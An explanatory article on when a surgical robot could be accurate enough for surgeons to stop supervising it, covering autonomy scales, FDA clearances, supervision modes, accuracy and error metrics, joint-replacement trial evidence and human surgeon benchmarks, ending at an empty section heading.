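# When a surgical robot is accurate enough for the surgeon to stop supervising

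## Surgical robots, their autonomy and the surgeon's supervision

A surgical robot is a machine with computer-controlled parts that hold, aim or move an instrument in or on a patient's body. Surgeons use these machines to remove a prostate or an appendix, fit an artificial knee, and perform a growing number of other operations. With most of them, the surgeon makes every movement and the machine reproduces it. A few can do part of the work on their own, such as milling a bone to fit an implant, while the surgeon watches and stands ready to stop them.

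Gallbladder removal illustrates the question of supervision. The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile and drains through a short duct. To remove it, the surgeon closes that duct with clips and cuts between them. The main bile duct runs close by, and cutting it by mistake can do the patient lasting damage. If a robot clipped and cut the correct duct as well as most surgeons do, would a surgeon still have to watch every movement? *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experimental robot, SRT-H, that has already done the clipping and cutting on eight gallbladders, though all eight were outside a living body.

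Whether a surgeon can stop supervising a robot depends on how much the robot decides for itself and how much harm the surgeon could prevent by watching. A robot can make many decisions under close supervision or very few with none, so autonomy is different from a lack of supervision, though the two are easily confused.

### Robots that surgeons steer and robots that move by themselves

The best-known surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of controls, and the instruments inside the patient copy those movements. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (2021), Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues call this "transparent teleoperation" and stress that the machine makes no decisions. It may shrink the surgeon's movements or filter out a tremor, but every cut begins as a movement of the surgeon's hand. Because the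 surgeon is performing the operation, there is no separate task of supervising the robot.

The TSolution One, a robot from Think Surgical, is used for knee and hip replacement. Its software designs a plan to fit the patient's anatomy. The robot then mills the bone by itself and would continue if the surgeon looked away, but the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool to check that it is working properly.

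A robot that moves by itself may still adapt poorly to change. Attanasio and colleagues distinguish automatic systems, which follow a predictable procedure with small adjustments and fail when conditions change too much, from autonomous systems, which can make a new plan. The difference matters more in soft tissue, which shifts, stretches and bleeds, than in bone, which keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) treats the ability to deal with the unexpected as the ultimate benchmark for comparing a robot with a human. It judged that the technology of the time fell short of this benchmark and argued for keeping a human in control, at least in the near term. If a robot cannot tell that something has gone wrong, a person has to watch for problems.

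The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices companies may sell in the United States, cleared its first surgical robot in 1993. This was AESOP, a voice-controlled arm that held the camera during keyhole surgery. In 2000, Intuitive introduced the da Vinci's style of remote control, which has dominated soft-tissue surgery since. Robots that carry out a plan of their own entered surgery separately, in narrow jobs such as harvesting hair follicles and shaping bone.

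### The autonomy levels

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed the scale that most later writers have adapted. It is modelled on the levels for self-driving cars and runs from 0, where the surgeon does everything, to 5, where the robot does everything. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reworked the scale for the operating room as the Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR).

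Any operation involves four jobs: generating the options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) takes these from an international technical report on medical equipment. In gallbladder removal, for example, they are working out where the clips could go, choosing a place, putting the clips on and checking that they hold. At higher levels of autonomy, the robot does more of these jobs.

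| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing of its own; the surgeon does all four jobs | Ordinary hand-held instruments (the da Vinci, on the 2017 scale) |
| 1: robot assistance | Steadies, guides or limits movements that the surgeon controls continuously | The da Vinci, on the LASR scale |
| 2: task autonomy | Executes a preset task after the surgeon supplies the details and starts it | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water |
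| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan for the individual patient and executes the version the surgeon approves | TSolution One |
| 4: high autonomy | Selects the plan itself, executes it once the surgeon approves, and can finish without help | No cleared robot; the 2017 analogy is a trainee operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5: full autonomy | Plans and performs the whole operation without approval or help | None; a "robotic surgeon" able to do all that a general surgeon does |

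The two scales define level 0 differently. Yang and colleagues include surgeon-steered robots in it, while Lee and colleagues reserve it for devices with no robotics at all, so the same robot is at level 1 on their scale. This is why Attanasio and colleagues describe commercial surgical robots as "solidly" at level 0 and Lee and colleagues put most of them at level 1, even though they are largely describing the same machines.

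Sources also disagree about the higher levels. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) places robotic bone milling at level 4, alongside laser eye surgery, because the machine removes tissue in a programmed sequence while the surgeon only supervises. Lee and colleagues place bone milling at level 3. By their definitions, a level 4 robot must choose the best plan itself, update it during the operation and be able to finish without the surgeon, which is much more than milling to an approved plan. Because assigning a level takes judgment, a claim that a robot has "reached level 4" means little unless the reader knows which scale was used and who interpreted it.

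A surgeon cannot tell from a robot's autonomy level how much supervision it needs, because the level does not measure how dangerous the work is or how well the robot does it. A level 3 robot taking hair from a scalp can do less damage than a level 1 robot working beside a major artery. Lee and colleagues state that risk depends on the procedure and that the surgeon may supervise at any level. Yang and colleagues had written that a level 3 surgical robot can perform a task "without close oversight", yet the surgeon using a TSolution One, which is at level 3, watches the cutter while it works.

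### How many robots the FDA has cleared at each level

Lee and colleagues, in *npj Digital Medicine*, reviewed 37,981 database records and found 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared from 2015 to 2023. Of these, 42 (86%) had level 1 autonomy, four (8%) had level 2 and three (6%) had level 3. None reached level 4 or 5. The FDA had first cleared 15 of the 49 before 2015 and cleared them again during the search period with new features.

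All three level 3 robots have narrow jobs. The TSolution One mills bone. The iSR'obot Mona Lisa proposes where to take samples from a prostate, lets the doctor change the proposal, and then positions a guide and a stopper for the needle. The ARTAS iX finds hair follicles on the scalp and harvests them for transplantation, allowing for the patient's movements. The FDA first cleared the biopsy and hair robots in 2011 and the bone robot in 2015, and it cleared no other level 3 robot in the following eight years. Growth at level 2 was also slow. One of the four robots at that level, the TMINI, is a handheld knee-surgery tool that corrects for the movement of the surgeon's hand.

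A single researcher did the screening, using FDA summaries and the websites of manufacturers and distributors, and the team counted successive generations of a robot as one. Another team might well have put a machine or two at a different level, but with 42 of the 49 robots at level 1, it would take many such changes to change the overall pattern. The thin evidence behind the clearances is more striking. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical testing data, including all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1.

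The robots cleared since then mostly have the same level of autonomy as the da Vinci. Alexander (2025), in *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*, reported the clearance of Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus. Johnson & Johnson's Ottava followed in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026). The surgeon steers all three from a console. The FDA had authorized more than 50 robotic systems by December 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise of autonomous*, but that total isn't broken down by level of autonomy, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 count.

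In March 2025 the FDA cleared a knee-replacement robot from Monogram Technologies that its new owner, Zimmer Biomet (2025), describes as "semi-autonomous". A clinical study of a "fully autonomous" version began that July. In 2026 the company called this version "surgeon-guided fully autonomous" in *Three Things You Won't Want to Miss at the 2026 AAOS Annual Meeting*, and MedTech Dive reports a planned launch in late 2027 or early 2028. These are marketing terms. On the LASR scale, full autonomy (level 5) means that the robot needs no surgeon, so a surgeon-guided robot can hardly qualify. It is also unclear from the label whether the surgeon approves the plan, watches the cutting or does both.

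Soft-tissue surgery is further behind. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon without being directly steered. About 70% of the studies dealt with moving the camera. The researchers in these studies tested the robots on artificial models, in simulation or on tissue outside the body, never on living patients. The FDA is still gathering views on how to evaluate autonomous devices, and held a two-day workshop on them in December 2026.

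### Accuracy, consistency, errors and interventions

Saying that a robot works "as well as most surgeons" can mean several things, and they need separate names.

Technical accuracy is how closely a physical result matches its target. If the plan puts a clip 5 millimetres from a junction and the clip lands 6 millimetres away, the robot has missed by 1 millimetre. Consistency is how little performance varies from case to case, including how rarely it is very bad. One robot might miss by 1 millimetre every time, while another misses by 0.9 millimetres in 99 cases and by 10.9 in the hundredth. Their average miss is the same, so it can't be used to tell them apart, but only the second robot would give a surgeon good reason to keep watching.

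A serious error is one that would cause lasting or dangerous harm if nobody corrected it in time. Clipping the main bile duct is a serious error, but placing a clip slightly crooked is not, as long as the clip holds. An error still counts as serious when the surgeon prevents the harm, for example by stopping the robot just before it cuts the wrong duct.

An intervention occurs when the supervising surgeon stops, corrects or takes over from the robot. Interventions do not correspond exactly to errors, because a cautious surgeon will sometimes stop a robot that was about to do the right thing, and an inattentive one will miss a mistake. Suppose a robot removes 100 gallbladders under supervision, no patient comes to harm, and the surgeon intervenes three times, twice to prevent a serious error and once needlessly. The lack of harm reflects the performance of the robot and the surgeon together,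 since without the surgeon the same operations might have injured two people.

### Four modes of supervision

Supervision here means that a surgeon checks a robot's work and can stop the robot, correct it or take over. Stepping back means reducing that checking by any amount. The surgeon can do this in stages, and at each stage gives up the chance to prevent a particular kind of harm.

Under the closest supervision, the surgeon watches continuously and has a control to stop the robot, as when a robot mills bone. The surgeon can prevent any error that is visible and slow enough to interrupt. If an instrument moves at 10 millimetres a second and the surgeon needs one second to notice a problem and react, the instrument travels a centimetre before it stops, which could injure a nearby bile duct. Other errors are hard to see. If the robot has matched the scan to the patient's bone incorrectly,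 it will cut smoothly in the wrong place, and the movement on the screen may look normal.

When the surgeon must approve each step, the robot shows what it intends to do and waits for agreement before acting. This can help prevent errors of judgment, because a surgeon who sees the robot propose a clip on the main bile duct can refuse. If the robot slips during an approved step, however, the surgeon can intervene only if they are also watching. Smaller steps give the surgeon more chances to object, so approving every clip allows more control than approving a single plan for the whole task. Lee and colleagues observe that the level 2 and 3 robots now in use control risk by requiring the surgeon to review and decide what the robot will do. They doubt that this will be enough for more autonomous robots.

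A surgeon on call is elsewhere while the robot works and comes when the robot or the staff in the room ask for help. The LASR definition of level 4 already allows a robot whose uncertainty passes a safe limit to request information from the surgeon or hand over control for a time, although it still has the surgeon supervising the procedure. An absent surgeon can prevent harm only if it is noticed and develops slowly enough for the surgeon to arrive. Slow bleeding may leave several minutes, but a cut through the wrong duct is over before anyone can call, and the surgeon arrives to repair it. If the robot makes an error while its estimated uncertainty is low, and nobody in the room notices, the surgeon is not called.

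Review after the operation is the loosest form of supervision. The surgeon goes through the video, the robot's records and the patient's recovery. Nobody is there to stop a serious error while the robot is making it, but review may still limit the harm. For example, a surgeon who spots a misplaced clip the same afternoon can operate again before the patient becomes seriously ill. Later patients benefit most, because a pattern of mistakes can lead the hospital to restrict or withdraw the robot.

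## Defining the task and choosing what to measure

The claim that a robot "can remove gallbladders safely without supervision" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which part of the operation the robot does, on which patients, or where the surgeon is. Two hospitals could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake if one tried the robot on healthy young patients with a surgeon at the table and the other tried it on patients with inflamed gallbladders with the surgeon down the corridor.

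### Writing the claim

A testable claim names the task, the points where it starts and ends, and the supervision that the surgeon would give up. It also states the operating conditions, meaning the patients, anatomy, equipment and setting to which it applies. Here is one for the cystic duct, the short duct that drains the gallbladder:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Put two clips on the cystic duct on the patient's side and one on the gallbladder's side, then cut between them |
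| Start | The surgeon has exposed the cystic duct and marked it on the screen |
| End | The duct is in two pieces and the camera shows every clip closed across it |
| Patients | Adults having a planned keyhole gallbladder removal |
| Exclusions | Acute inflammation; earlier surgery near the liver; a suspected stone in the main bile duct; a cystic duct too short or too wide for the clips; unusual duct anatomy |
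| Equipment and setting | One model of robot, with a stated software version, camera and type of clip, in a hospital where a surgeon can reach the table within two minutes |
| Supervision removed | Continuous watching; the surgeon is on call instead |

SRT-H's work on eight gallbladders outside the body falls well short of these conditions, since there was no breathing, bleeding patient.

The starting point matters more than anything else in this table. Surgeons who cut the main bile duct have usually mistaken it for the cystic duct, but in this task the surgeon identifies the ducts before the robot starts. A robot that passed would have shown only that it can clip and cut a duct that somebody else identified. If the manufacturer wanted the surgeon to leave earlier, it would have to test the robot on a harder task that starts earlier.

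Researchers have to follow patients well beyond the end of the task, which takes only minutes, because a clip that looks closed on camera can still leak bile three days later.

Exclusions are the easiest part of a claim to abuse. A scan or the patient's notes will reveal some of them before the operation. Others, such as an unusually short duct, may become visible only during the operation, so someone competent still has to look before the robot starts, and that inspection is part of the remaining supervision. If staff discover an exclusion after the robot has started, that patient has to stay in the robot's results. Otherwise a developer could explain away almost any failure by saying the patient never belonged in the test. A long list of exclusions also makes the operation easier for human surgeons, so if all of the robot's patients have straightforward anatomy, the surgeons in the comparison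 need similar patients.

Anyone who claims that a surgical robot is accurate enough for the surgeon to stop supervising has to specify which kind of supervision would end, because each kind prevents different errors. If a robot did well while the surgeon approved every clip position, that would be weak evidence that the surgeon could leave the room.

### Three kinds of measure

Researchers can measure technical accuracy almost immediately, from the video or a scan. Every operation, including an uneventful one, provides a measurement, so a few dozen cases are already informative. But technical accuracy only measures how closely the robot followed the plan. A clip placed a tenth of a millimetre from its target scores very well even if the plan targeted the wrong duct.

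Errors and near misses during the operation take a little longer to measure, because someone has to review the recording. A near miss is an error that could have harmed the patient but didn't, either because the surgeon stepped in or by luck. For example, the blade might touch the main bile duct without cutting it, or a clip might slide off and the robot replace it. Reviewers can disagree about what counts, so they need written definitions, and ideally they shouldn't know whether a robot or a surgeon was operating. This is probably the most useful early measure for deciding whether the surgeon can stop supervising, because near misses are the best available indication of what would have happened with nobody watching.

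Patients care about clinical outcomes, and tracking these can reveal harm that nobody thought to look for, but some outcomes take a long time to appear. A bile leak usually appears within days, but scarring that narrows the bile duct can take months or years to cause trouble. The worst outcomes are so rare that measuring them requires a great many cases, and they depend on the patient's general health and the rest of the operation as well as on the robot. Surgeons with better technique tend to have fewer complications, but that doesn't mean every gain in a robot's precision will help a patient.

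The choice of clinical outcome also needs care. Hip replacement researchers usually count revisions, in which a surgeon exchanges the implant. Lamb, Sayers and Wilkinson (2025) point out in *The association between implant design, age, sex and the rate of major reoperation* that this count misses major repeat operations that leave the implant in place. Similarly, a count of repeat operations after gallbladder removal would miss a bile leak that a doctor drained through a needle.

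### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a clip becomes dangerous if it lands more than 2 millimetres nearer to the main bile duct than planned. Robot A's clips land 1.0 millimetre too near on average, with a standard deviation (how widely results spread around their average) of 0.3 millimetres. Robot B's land 0.8 millimetres too near on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 millimetres. Both robots' errors follow the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve. Judged by average error, B is the better robot.

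To find out how often each robot exceeds the tolerance, take the distance from its average to the limit and divide by the standard deviation:

- Robot A: (2.0 − 1.0) / 0.3 = 3.33
- Robot B: (2.0 − 0.8) / 0.8 = 1.50

In a normal distribution, about 0.04% of results lie more than 3.33 standard deviations above the average, and about 6.7% lie more than 1.5 above it. In 10,000 operations, A would exceed the tolerance about 4 times and B about 670 times. Even if engineers corrected B's average error to zero, B would still exceed the tolerance in about 0.6% of cases, some 14 times as often as A, so it needs to become more consistent.

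But the 0.04% for robot A assumes that errors follow a bell curve, and that assumption is least reliable for the largest errors. Small errors of aim may well follow the curve, but mistaking one duct for another is a different kind of failure. A robot that did so once in 200 operations would have a serious error rate of 0.5%, more than ten times what the calculation predicts for A. A developer who estimated the standard deviation from the first 50 operations would probably have seen no such mistake. So a report of a robot's accuracy should include the share of cases beyond the tolerance and a description of the worst ones, as well as the average and the spread.

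Real measurements can show the same gap between the average and the extremes. After a hip replacement, one leg may be longer than the other. In one study covered by a 2026 review, *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, the average difference was 2.9 millimetres after robotic surgery and 5.8 millimetres after conventional surgery. But 15.1% of the conventional patients had a difference of more than 10 millimetres, and none of the robotic patients did.

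Averaging can also hide a bad result inside a single operation. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an AI system that directs a robot through the six bone cuts of a knee replacement. A trial succeeds if the robot makes all six cuts and the average deviation from the plan across the six surfaces is within a tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 millimetres, a robot could pass with five cuts off by 1 millimetre and a sixth off by 6, because the average is 1.8. The paper reports a success rate of 86% over seven bench trials on a knee prosthesis, but a surgeon can't tell from that figure whether any one cut was badly wrong.

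### Whether accuracy predicts benefit

A tolerance of 2 millimetres is useful only if we know that larger errors harm patients. Hip and knee replacements are good operations for checking this, because robots have been more accurate than surgeons' hands in them for over twenty years and researchers have followed the patients.

The oldest of these trials, and still the most instructive, tested ROBODOC, an ancestor of the TSolution One. ROBODOC milled the cavity in the thighbone for the stem of an artificial hip. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, randomly assigned 74 patients to the robot and 80 to conventional surgery. The robot did clearly better on the position of the implant. The difference in length between a patient's legs averaged 1.8 millimetres after robotic surgery and 9.6 after manual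 surgery, and the stem was out of line with the thighbone by 0.34° and 0.84° respectively.

Other results were much worse. The new hip dislocated in 11 of the 61 patients in whom the robot finished its work (18%), against 3 of the 80 in the manual group (4%). Eight of the 61 needed another operation because of repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp, compared with none in the manual group. In all the repeat operations, the surgeons found a ruptured tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the hip. Honl and colleagues believed muscle damage had caused the extra dislocations. Even careful measurements of the bone and implant would not have revealed this damage.

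The robot also failed in 13 of its 74 operations, and the surgeons had to finish by hand. The 18% dislocation rate excludes those 13 patients. Even if none of them had a dislocation, the rate among all 74 would be 15%, about four times the manual rate. The failures also matter when deciding whether surgeons can stop supervising, because with no surgeon at hand, each would have left an anaesthetised patient with an unfinished operation.

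The timing of the measurements also mattered. Patients who had robotic surgery scored better on one of the three measures of hip function at six months and on two at a year, but by two years there was no difference on any of them. A trial that ended at twelve months and measured only function would have favoured the robot.

The dislocation rate is historical and isn't a forecast for present-day machines. *Beyond Precision*, a recent article on robotic joint replacement, cites a single-centre study in which the odds of a repeat operation for dislocation were 70% lower with robotic assistance. The overall evidence is less encouraging. In the *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty* (2026), 93% of the delegates agreed that robotic hip replacement does not significantly reduce dislocations, although it may place the parts more precisely. One reason they give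 is that the safe position of the parts for each patient is still unknown.

The best recent trial in knees is RACER-Knee, which Helen Parsons, Andrew Metcalfe and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in August 2026. It compared conventional knee replacement with surgery using the Mako, a robotic arm that the surgeon controls. The trial included 339 patients and 33 surgeons at ten British hospitals, according to the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes*. To keep patients from guessing which operation they had had, the researchers gave everybody the same scan beforehand and gave patients in the conventional group sham cuts where the robot's tracking pins would have gone (Vaishya, *RACER-Knee Trial*, 2026).

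Leg alignment differed from the plan by an average of 2.0° with the robot and 2.8° without it. The main outcome was the Forgotten Joint Score, which runs from 0 to 100, where a higher score means the patient notices the artificial joint less in daily life. After a year, the average score was 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it. After adjustment, conventional surgery scored 1.5 points higher than robotic surgery (95% confidence interval, 7.5 points higher to 4.5 points lower). The researchers designed the trial to detect a 12-point difference, so they could rule out a benefit of that size with some confidence. Sixteen patients in each group had a serious adverse event.

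In RACER-Knee, patients did about as well with the robot as without it. This is sometimes taken as a defeat for the robot, though similar outcomes might be enough for a hospital that hoped to reduce supervision. But the surgeon controlled the Mako robot throughout, so the trial is evidence about a surgeon and a robot working together.

A 2025 review of trials, *Robotic vs. conventional total knee arthroplasty over two decades*, found that robots reduced large errors as well as the average error, but patients still did not do significantly better. In the four studies that reported it, the share of knees more than 3° from a neutral alignment was 10 to 24 percentage points lower with a robot, and in one of them it fell from 24% to zero. If large errors are what harm patients, this reduction should have improved their outcomes.

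The 3° limit may classify the wrong knees as outliers. In *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty demonstrates superior early functional outcomes*, Migliorini, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) note that roughly half of people without arthritis don't have a neutral alignment, so an outlier may resemble the knee the patient was born with. Edward Davis, one of the two surgeons who led RACER-Knee, said similarly of the trial's result that surgeons need to understand the ideal position better before they can take full advantage of a robot's precision.

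Migliorini and colleagues' own study at a German hospital is the main recent evidence on the other side. Of 845 patients, those who had robotic surgery reported less pain and better function after a year. They averaged about 6 points better on the WOMAC, a 96-point questionnaire on pain, stiffness and function. But the hospital's appointment system assigned patients to surgeons, and two surgeons did the robotic operations while two others did the conventional ones. The robotic surgeons also used a different plan, which they fitted to each patient's anatomy and adjusted for ligament tension before cutting. Migliorini and colleagues doubt that precision alone explains the benefit and credit this way of working. They also excluded any patient whose surgery or rehabilitation departed from the plan. A test of whether a robot can be left alone could not justify excluding them, because they are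 the patients who most need a supervising surgeon.

A smaller randomised trial compared a handheld robot with computer navigation, and its result falls somewhere in between. The researchers randomised 220 patients and analysed 200, according to OrthoEvidence (2026). After two years, patients in the robot group had better scores on several measures, but by less than the smallest difference that matters clinically.

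There is some evidence that position matters a great deal for a small minority of patients. *The accuracy of radiographic peer review* (Diayar, 2026) covers 7,218 hip and knee replacements in South Africa whose X-rays experienced surgeons had rated. The surgeons rated 161 of the joints, about 2%, "suboptimal". At any given time, those joints were 9.4 times as likely as the "good" ones to need revision for a reason other than infection (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 24.5). For the 1,931 joints rated "acceptable", the increase was not statistically significant. If the British patients were similar, RACER-Knee would have included only seven or eight suboptimal joints, too few to affect an average score.

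A much larger study might therefore find a benefit that RACER-Knee could not, but the largest studies so far have not found one overall. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic hip and knee surgery does not reduce risk of repeat surgery* (2026) describes two studies in the *BMJ* that drew on more than a million joint replacements in Britain's National Joint Registry from 2018 to 2024. Robotic hip patients had fewer repeat operations for problems with the implant's position, as one would hope from a more accurate machine, but not fewer in total. For knees there was no difference at all. The patients were not randomised, so the researchers could balance the groups only for differences they knew about, and the follow-up was short for implants that should last for decades.

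Poor accuracy is therefore a stronger reason to keep supervising a robot than good accuracy is to stop. Robot B should fail on its accuracy alone if the 2-millimetre limit marks real danger. Robot A's accuracy justifies the next test, in which researchers would count errors of every kind and follow the patients.

### Weighting errors by severity

Once researchers count errors of every kind, they have to decide how to add them up. A clip that the robot drops and replaces costs half a minute. A cut main bile duct can mean major reconstructive surgery and years of illness. Suppose that two more robots have these records:

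| Errors per 1,000 operations | Robot C | Robot D |
|---|---|---|
| Clip that the robot had to replace | 60 | 20 |
| Bile leak that needed treatment | 5 | 2 |
| Cut main bile duct | 1 | 2 |

Robot D makes 24 errors and robot C makes 66, so D is better by a simple count. If a replaced clip has a weight of 1, a bile leak 20 and a cut bile duct 50, C scores 210 and D scores 160, so D is still better. If a cut bile duct has a weight of 200 instead, C scores 360 and D scores 460, so C is better. The ranking changes at a weight of 100. It is easy to judge that one ruined bile duct is worse than a hundred replaced clips, but the same arithmetic applies to harder comparisons, such as how many leaks equal one bile duct injury, and sensible people will disagree about those.

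Surgeons already have ways to grade harm. The Clavien–Dindo scale grades complications by the treatment they require, from grade I for a minor departure from normal recovery to grade V for death. The Comprehensive Complication Index combines a patient's complications into one number from 0 to 100, using weights based on patients' and doctors' ratings of severity. Both scales cover only harm that has happened. For an error that the surgeon corrected, reviewers have to estimate the harm it would have done. If the plan is for the surgeon to stop supervising, they have to give that estimated harm almost the same weight as actual harm, because the surgeon would no longer be there to correct the error.

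The manufacturer shouldn't set the weights, because it has a financial interest in the result. Surgeons know best what each injury leads to, but they don't live with the consequences, and they may treat the complications they see every week as routine. It seems right for surgeons to describe the consequences and for patients to say how bad they are. People who have never had a bile duct injury may misjudge it, and those who have had one are a small and unusual group, so a panel should include both.

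No set of weights should allow a robot to make up for deadly errors by dropping fewer clips. The simplest safeguard is a separate limit on each kind of serious error, which the robot must stay within whatever its total score. The panel should set the limits and weights before anyone sees the results, and the researchers should publish the raw counts so that a hospital or patient who would weigh the errors differently can recalculate the score.

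## Measuring the average human practitioner

To tell whether a robot that makes a serious error in 2% of operations is safer than a surgeon, researchers have to count the errors of surgeons who do the same task on similar patients. This human benchmark can be harder to obtain than the robot's record, because a robot can log every movement and most surgeons have no such log. Surgeons' error rates also vary so much that whether the robot passes can depend on which surgeons researchers measure.

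### How much surgeons differ

The best-known evidence comes from a study of 20 weight-loss surgeons in Michigan, *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013). Each surgeon sent in one video of a keyhole gastric bypass, an operation that makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the gut. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose operation they were watching, rated each video from 1 to 5. The 20 surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared the ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients in a registry of operations and recoveries.

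| Outcome, adjusted for patients' risk | Top quarter of surgeons by skill | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Deaths | 0.05% | 0.26% |
| Repeat operations | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Length of operation | 98 minutes | 137 minutes |

Patients of the lowest-rated surgeons were nearly three times as likely to have a complication, and about five times as likely to die, as patients of the highest-rated. In an interview with Reames (2013), in *Technical Skill and Surgical Outcomes*, Birkmeyer said that all the surgeons were fully trained and practising in a single specialty. Neither extra specialist training nor years in practice seemed to explain the differences in skill, so a benchmark built from "fully qualified surgeons" could fall almost anywhere in this range.

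The gap varies by operation. Varban, Thumma and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, repeated the exercise with 25 surgeons and a simpler weight-loss operation, in which the surgeon removes part of the stomach and leaves the intestine as it is. The ratings varied about as much as before, from 2.73 to 4.60, but had no clear relation to the overall complication rate. However, surgeons rated in the top quarter had a repeat-operation rate of 0.24%, compared with 0.92% for those in the bottom quarter.

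Skill at one operation may not predict results at another. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* compared surgeons' skill ratings for gastric bypass with their results in a simpler operation. The complication rate in the simpler operation was 5.7% for the top-rated surgeons and 5.5% for the bottom-rated ones. A benchmark for clipping the cystic duct therefore has to come from surgeons performing that task.

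Surgeons' results still differ when they operate through a robot. Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024), in *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, rated ten surgeons who used a surgeon-steered robot to cut tumours out of kidneys. For each extra point of skill on a five-point scale, the share of patients with cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue was 8.2 percentage points lower. The study covered only ten surgeons, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

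### The average surgeon and the average operation

Because surgeons differ, "the average" has more than one meaning. Imagine ten surgeons who do the same operation. Five do it 200 times each and make a serious error in 1% of cases. The other five do it 20 times each and make a serious error in 5%.

- Average over surgeons: (5 × 1% + 5 × 5%) / 10 = 3%
- Average over operations: (10 + 5) errors / 1,100 operations = 1.36%

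A robot with a serious error rate of 2% would have a lower rate than the average surgeon but a higher rate than the average across all operations. Its manufacturer and a critic could therefore each truthfully cite the comparison that supports their case.

Real surgeons show the same pattern. According to figures quoted in *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety*, surgeons in the lowest skill group did about 53 gastric bypasses a year and those in the highest about 157. Combining those caseloads with the complication rates that Birkmeyer and colleagues found in their top and bottom quarters gives an average of 9.9% over surgeons and 7.5% over operations. This calculation leaves out the middle half of surgeons, so it only illustrates the size of the gap.

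The average over operations is the risk that a randomly chosen patient faces today, so it is the more natural benchmark for a robot that would take over the operation everywhere. But a robot might replace only some surgeons. If the 2% robot did all 1,100 operations in the example, serious errors would rise from 15 to 22. If it replaced only the five surgeons who operate rarely, errors among their 100 patients would fall from 5 to 2. A hospital should therefore compare the robot with the surgeons it would replace. Whether matching any average is good enough is a separate question.

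### Choosing the surgeons, the instruments and the patients

Researchers building a benchmark must first decide whom to sample. Trainees, general surgeons and specialists may all remove gallbladders, and a robot that outperforms trainees may still be much worse than a specialist in liver surgery. For the cystic duct task, the fair approach is to list everyone who removes gallbladders in the hospitals where the robot would work and draw at random from all their operations. Each operation then has the same chance of selection, so busy surgeons count for more. To estimate the average over surgeons, the researchers would instead draw surgeons at random and take the same number of operations from each.

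Instruments can affect scores as much as the surgeon does. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, tested eight junior and five senior surgeons on peg transfer, a standard training exercise. The surgeon moves six small objects across a pegboard, passing each from one hand to the other, and then moves them back. They used hand-held instruments, a human-shaped robot that held similar instruments, and a da Vinci Xi. The surgeons steered both robots, so the scores include no autonomous work.

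The score gives equal weight to time and dropped pegs:

S = 100 × (1 − (0.5t′ + 0.5e′))

Here t′ is the time taken, rescaled so that the fastest trial in the study is 0 and the slowest is 1. The number of drops, e′, is rescaled in the same way. A surgeon with the fastest time and the fewest drops would score 100.

| Average peg-transfer score | Hand-held instruments | Humanoid robot | da Vinci Xi |
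|---|---|---|---|
| Junior surgeons | 57.9 | 79.5 | 96.9 |
| Senior surgeons | 85.6 | 93.6 | 98.7 |

An autonomous robot that scored 90 on this scale would beat both junior and senior surgeons using hand-held instruments. It would beat junior surgeons steering the humanoid but lose to senior ones, and it would lose to both groups using the da Vinci. Changing the equipment moved the junior surgeons' average by 39 points, more than the 28 points that separated junior from senior surgeons using hand-held instruments.

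The manual scores are a poor guide to ordinary keyhole surgery, though. The hand-held instruments had jointed wrists, which *LapSurgie* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes as very difficult to use without extensive training, and the surgeons had about five minutes to practise. Even the senior surgeons took 450 seconds on average, although the exercise normally has a 300-second limit. A developer who used these scores as the human benchmark would be comparing a robot with surgeons using unfamiliar tools.

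Another problem is that the scale runs from the best trial in the study to the worst, so a few very slow attempts push the other scores close together near the top. On the da Vinci, junior surgeons averaged 147 seconds and senior surgeons 78, yet their scores differ by less than two points. Some results also seem to be missing, because the published averages for the whole group fit the junior and senior averages only if six of the eight juniors had a valid result with the hand-held instruments. If the other two could not finish, the manual score is too high.

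The last choice is which patients to include, and the robot's exclusions must also apply to the surgeons' patients. Researchers can remove patients with inflamed gallbladders from a registry if hospitals recorded the inflammation. If nobody recorded the length of the cystic duct, someone would have to watch video of the surgeons' operations to exclude patients with short ducts. That person shouldn't know how the operations turned out, because they might otherwise decide that a patient with a bad result had difficult anatomy.

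### Adjusting for patients' risk

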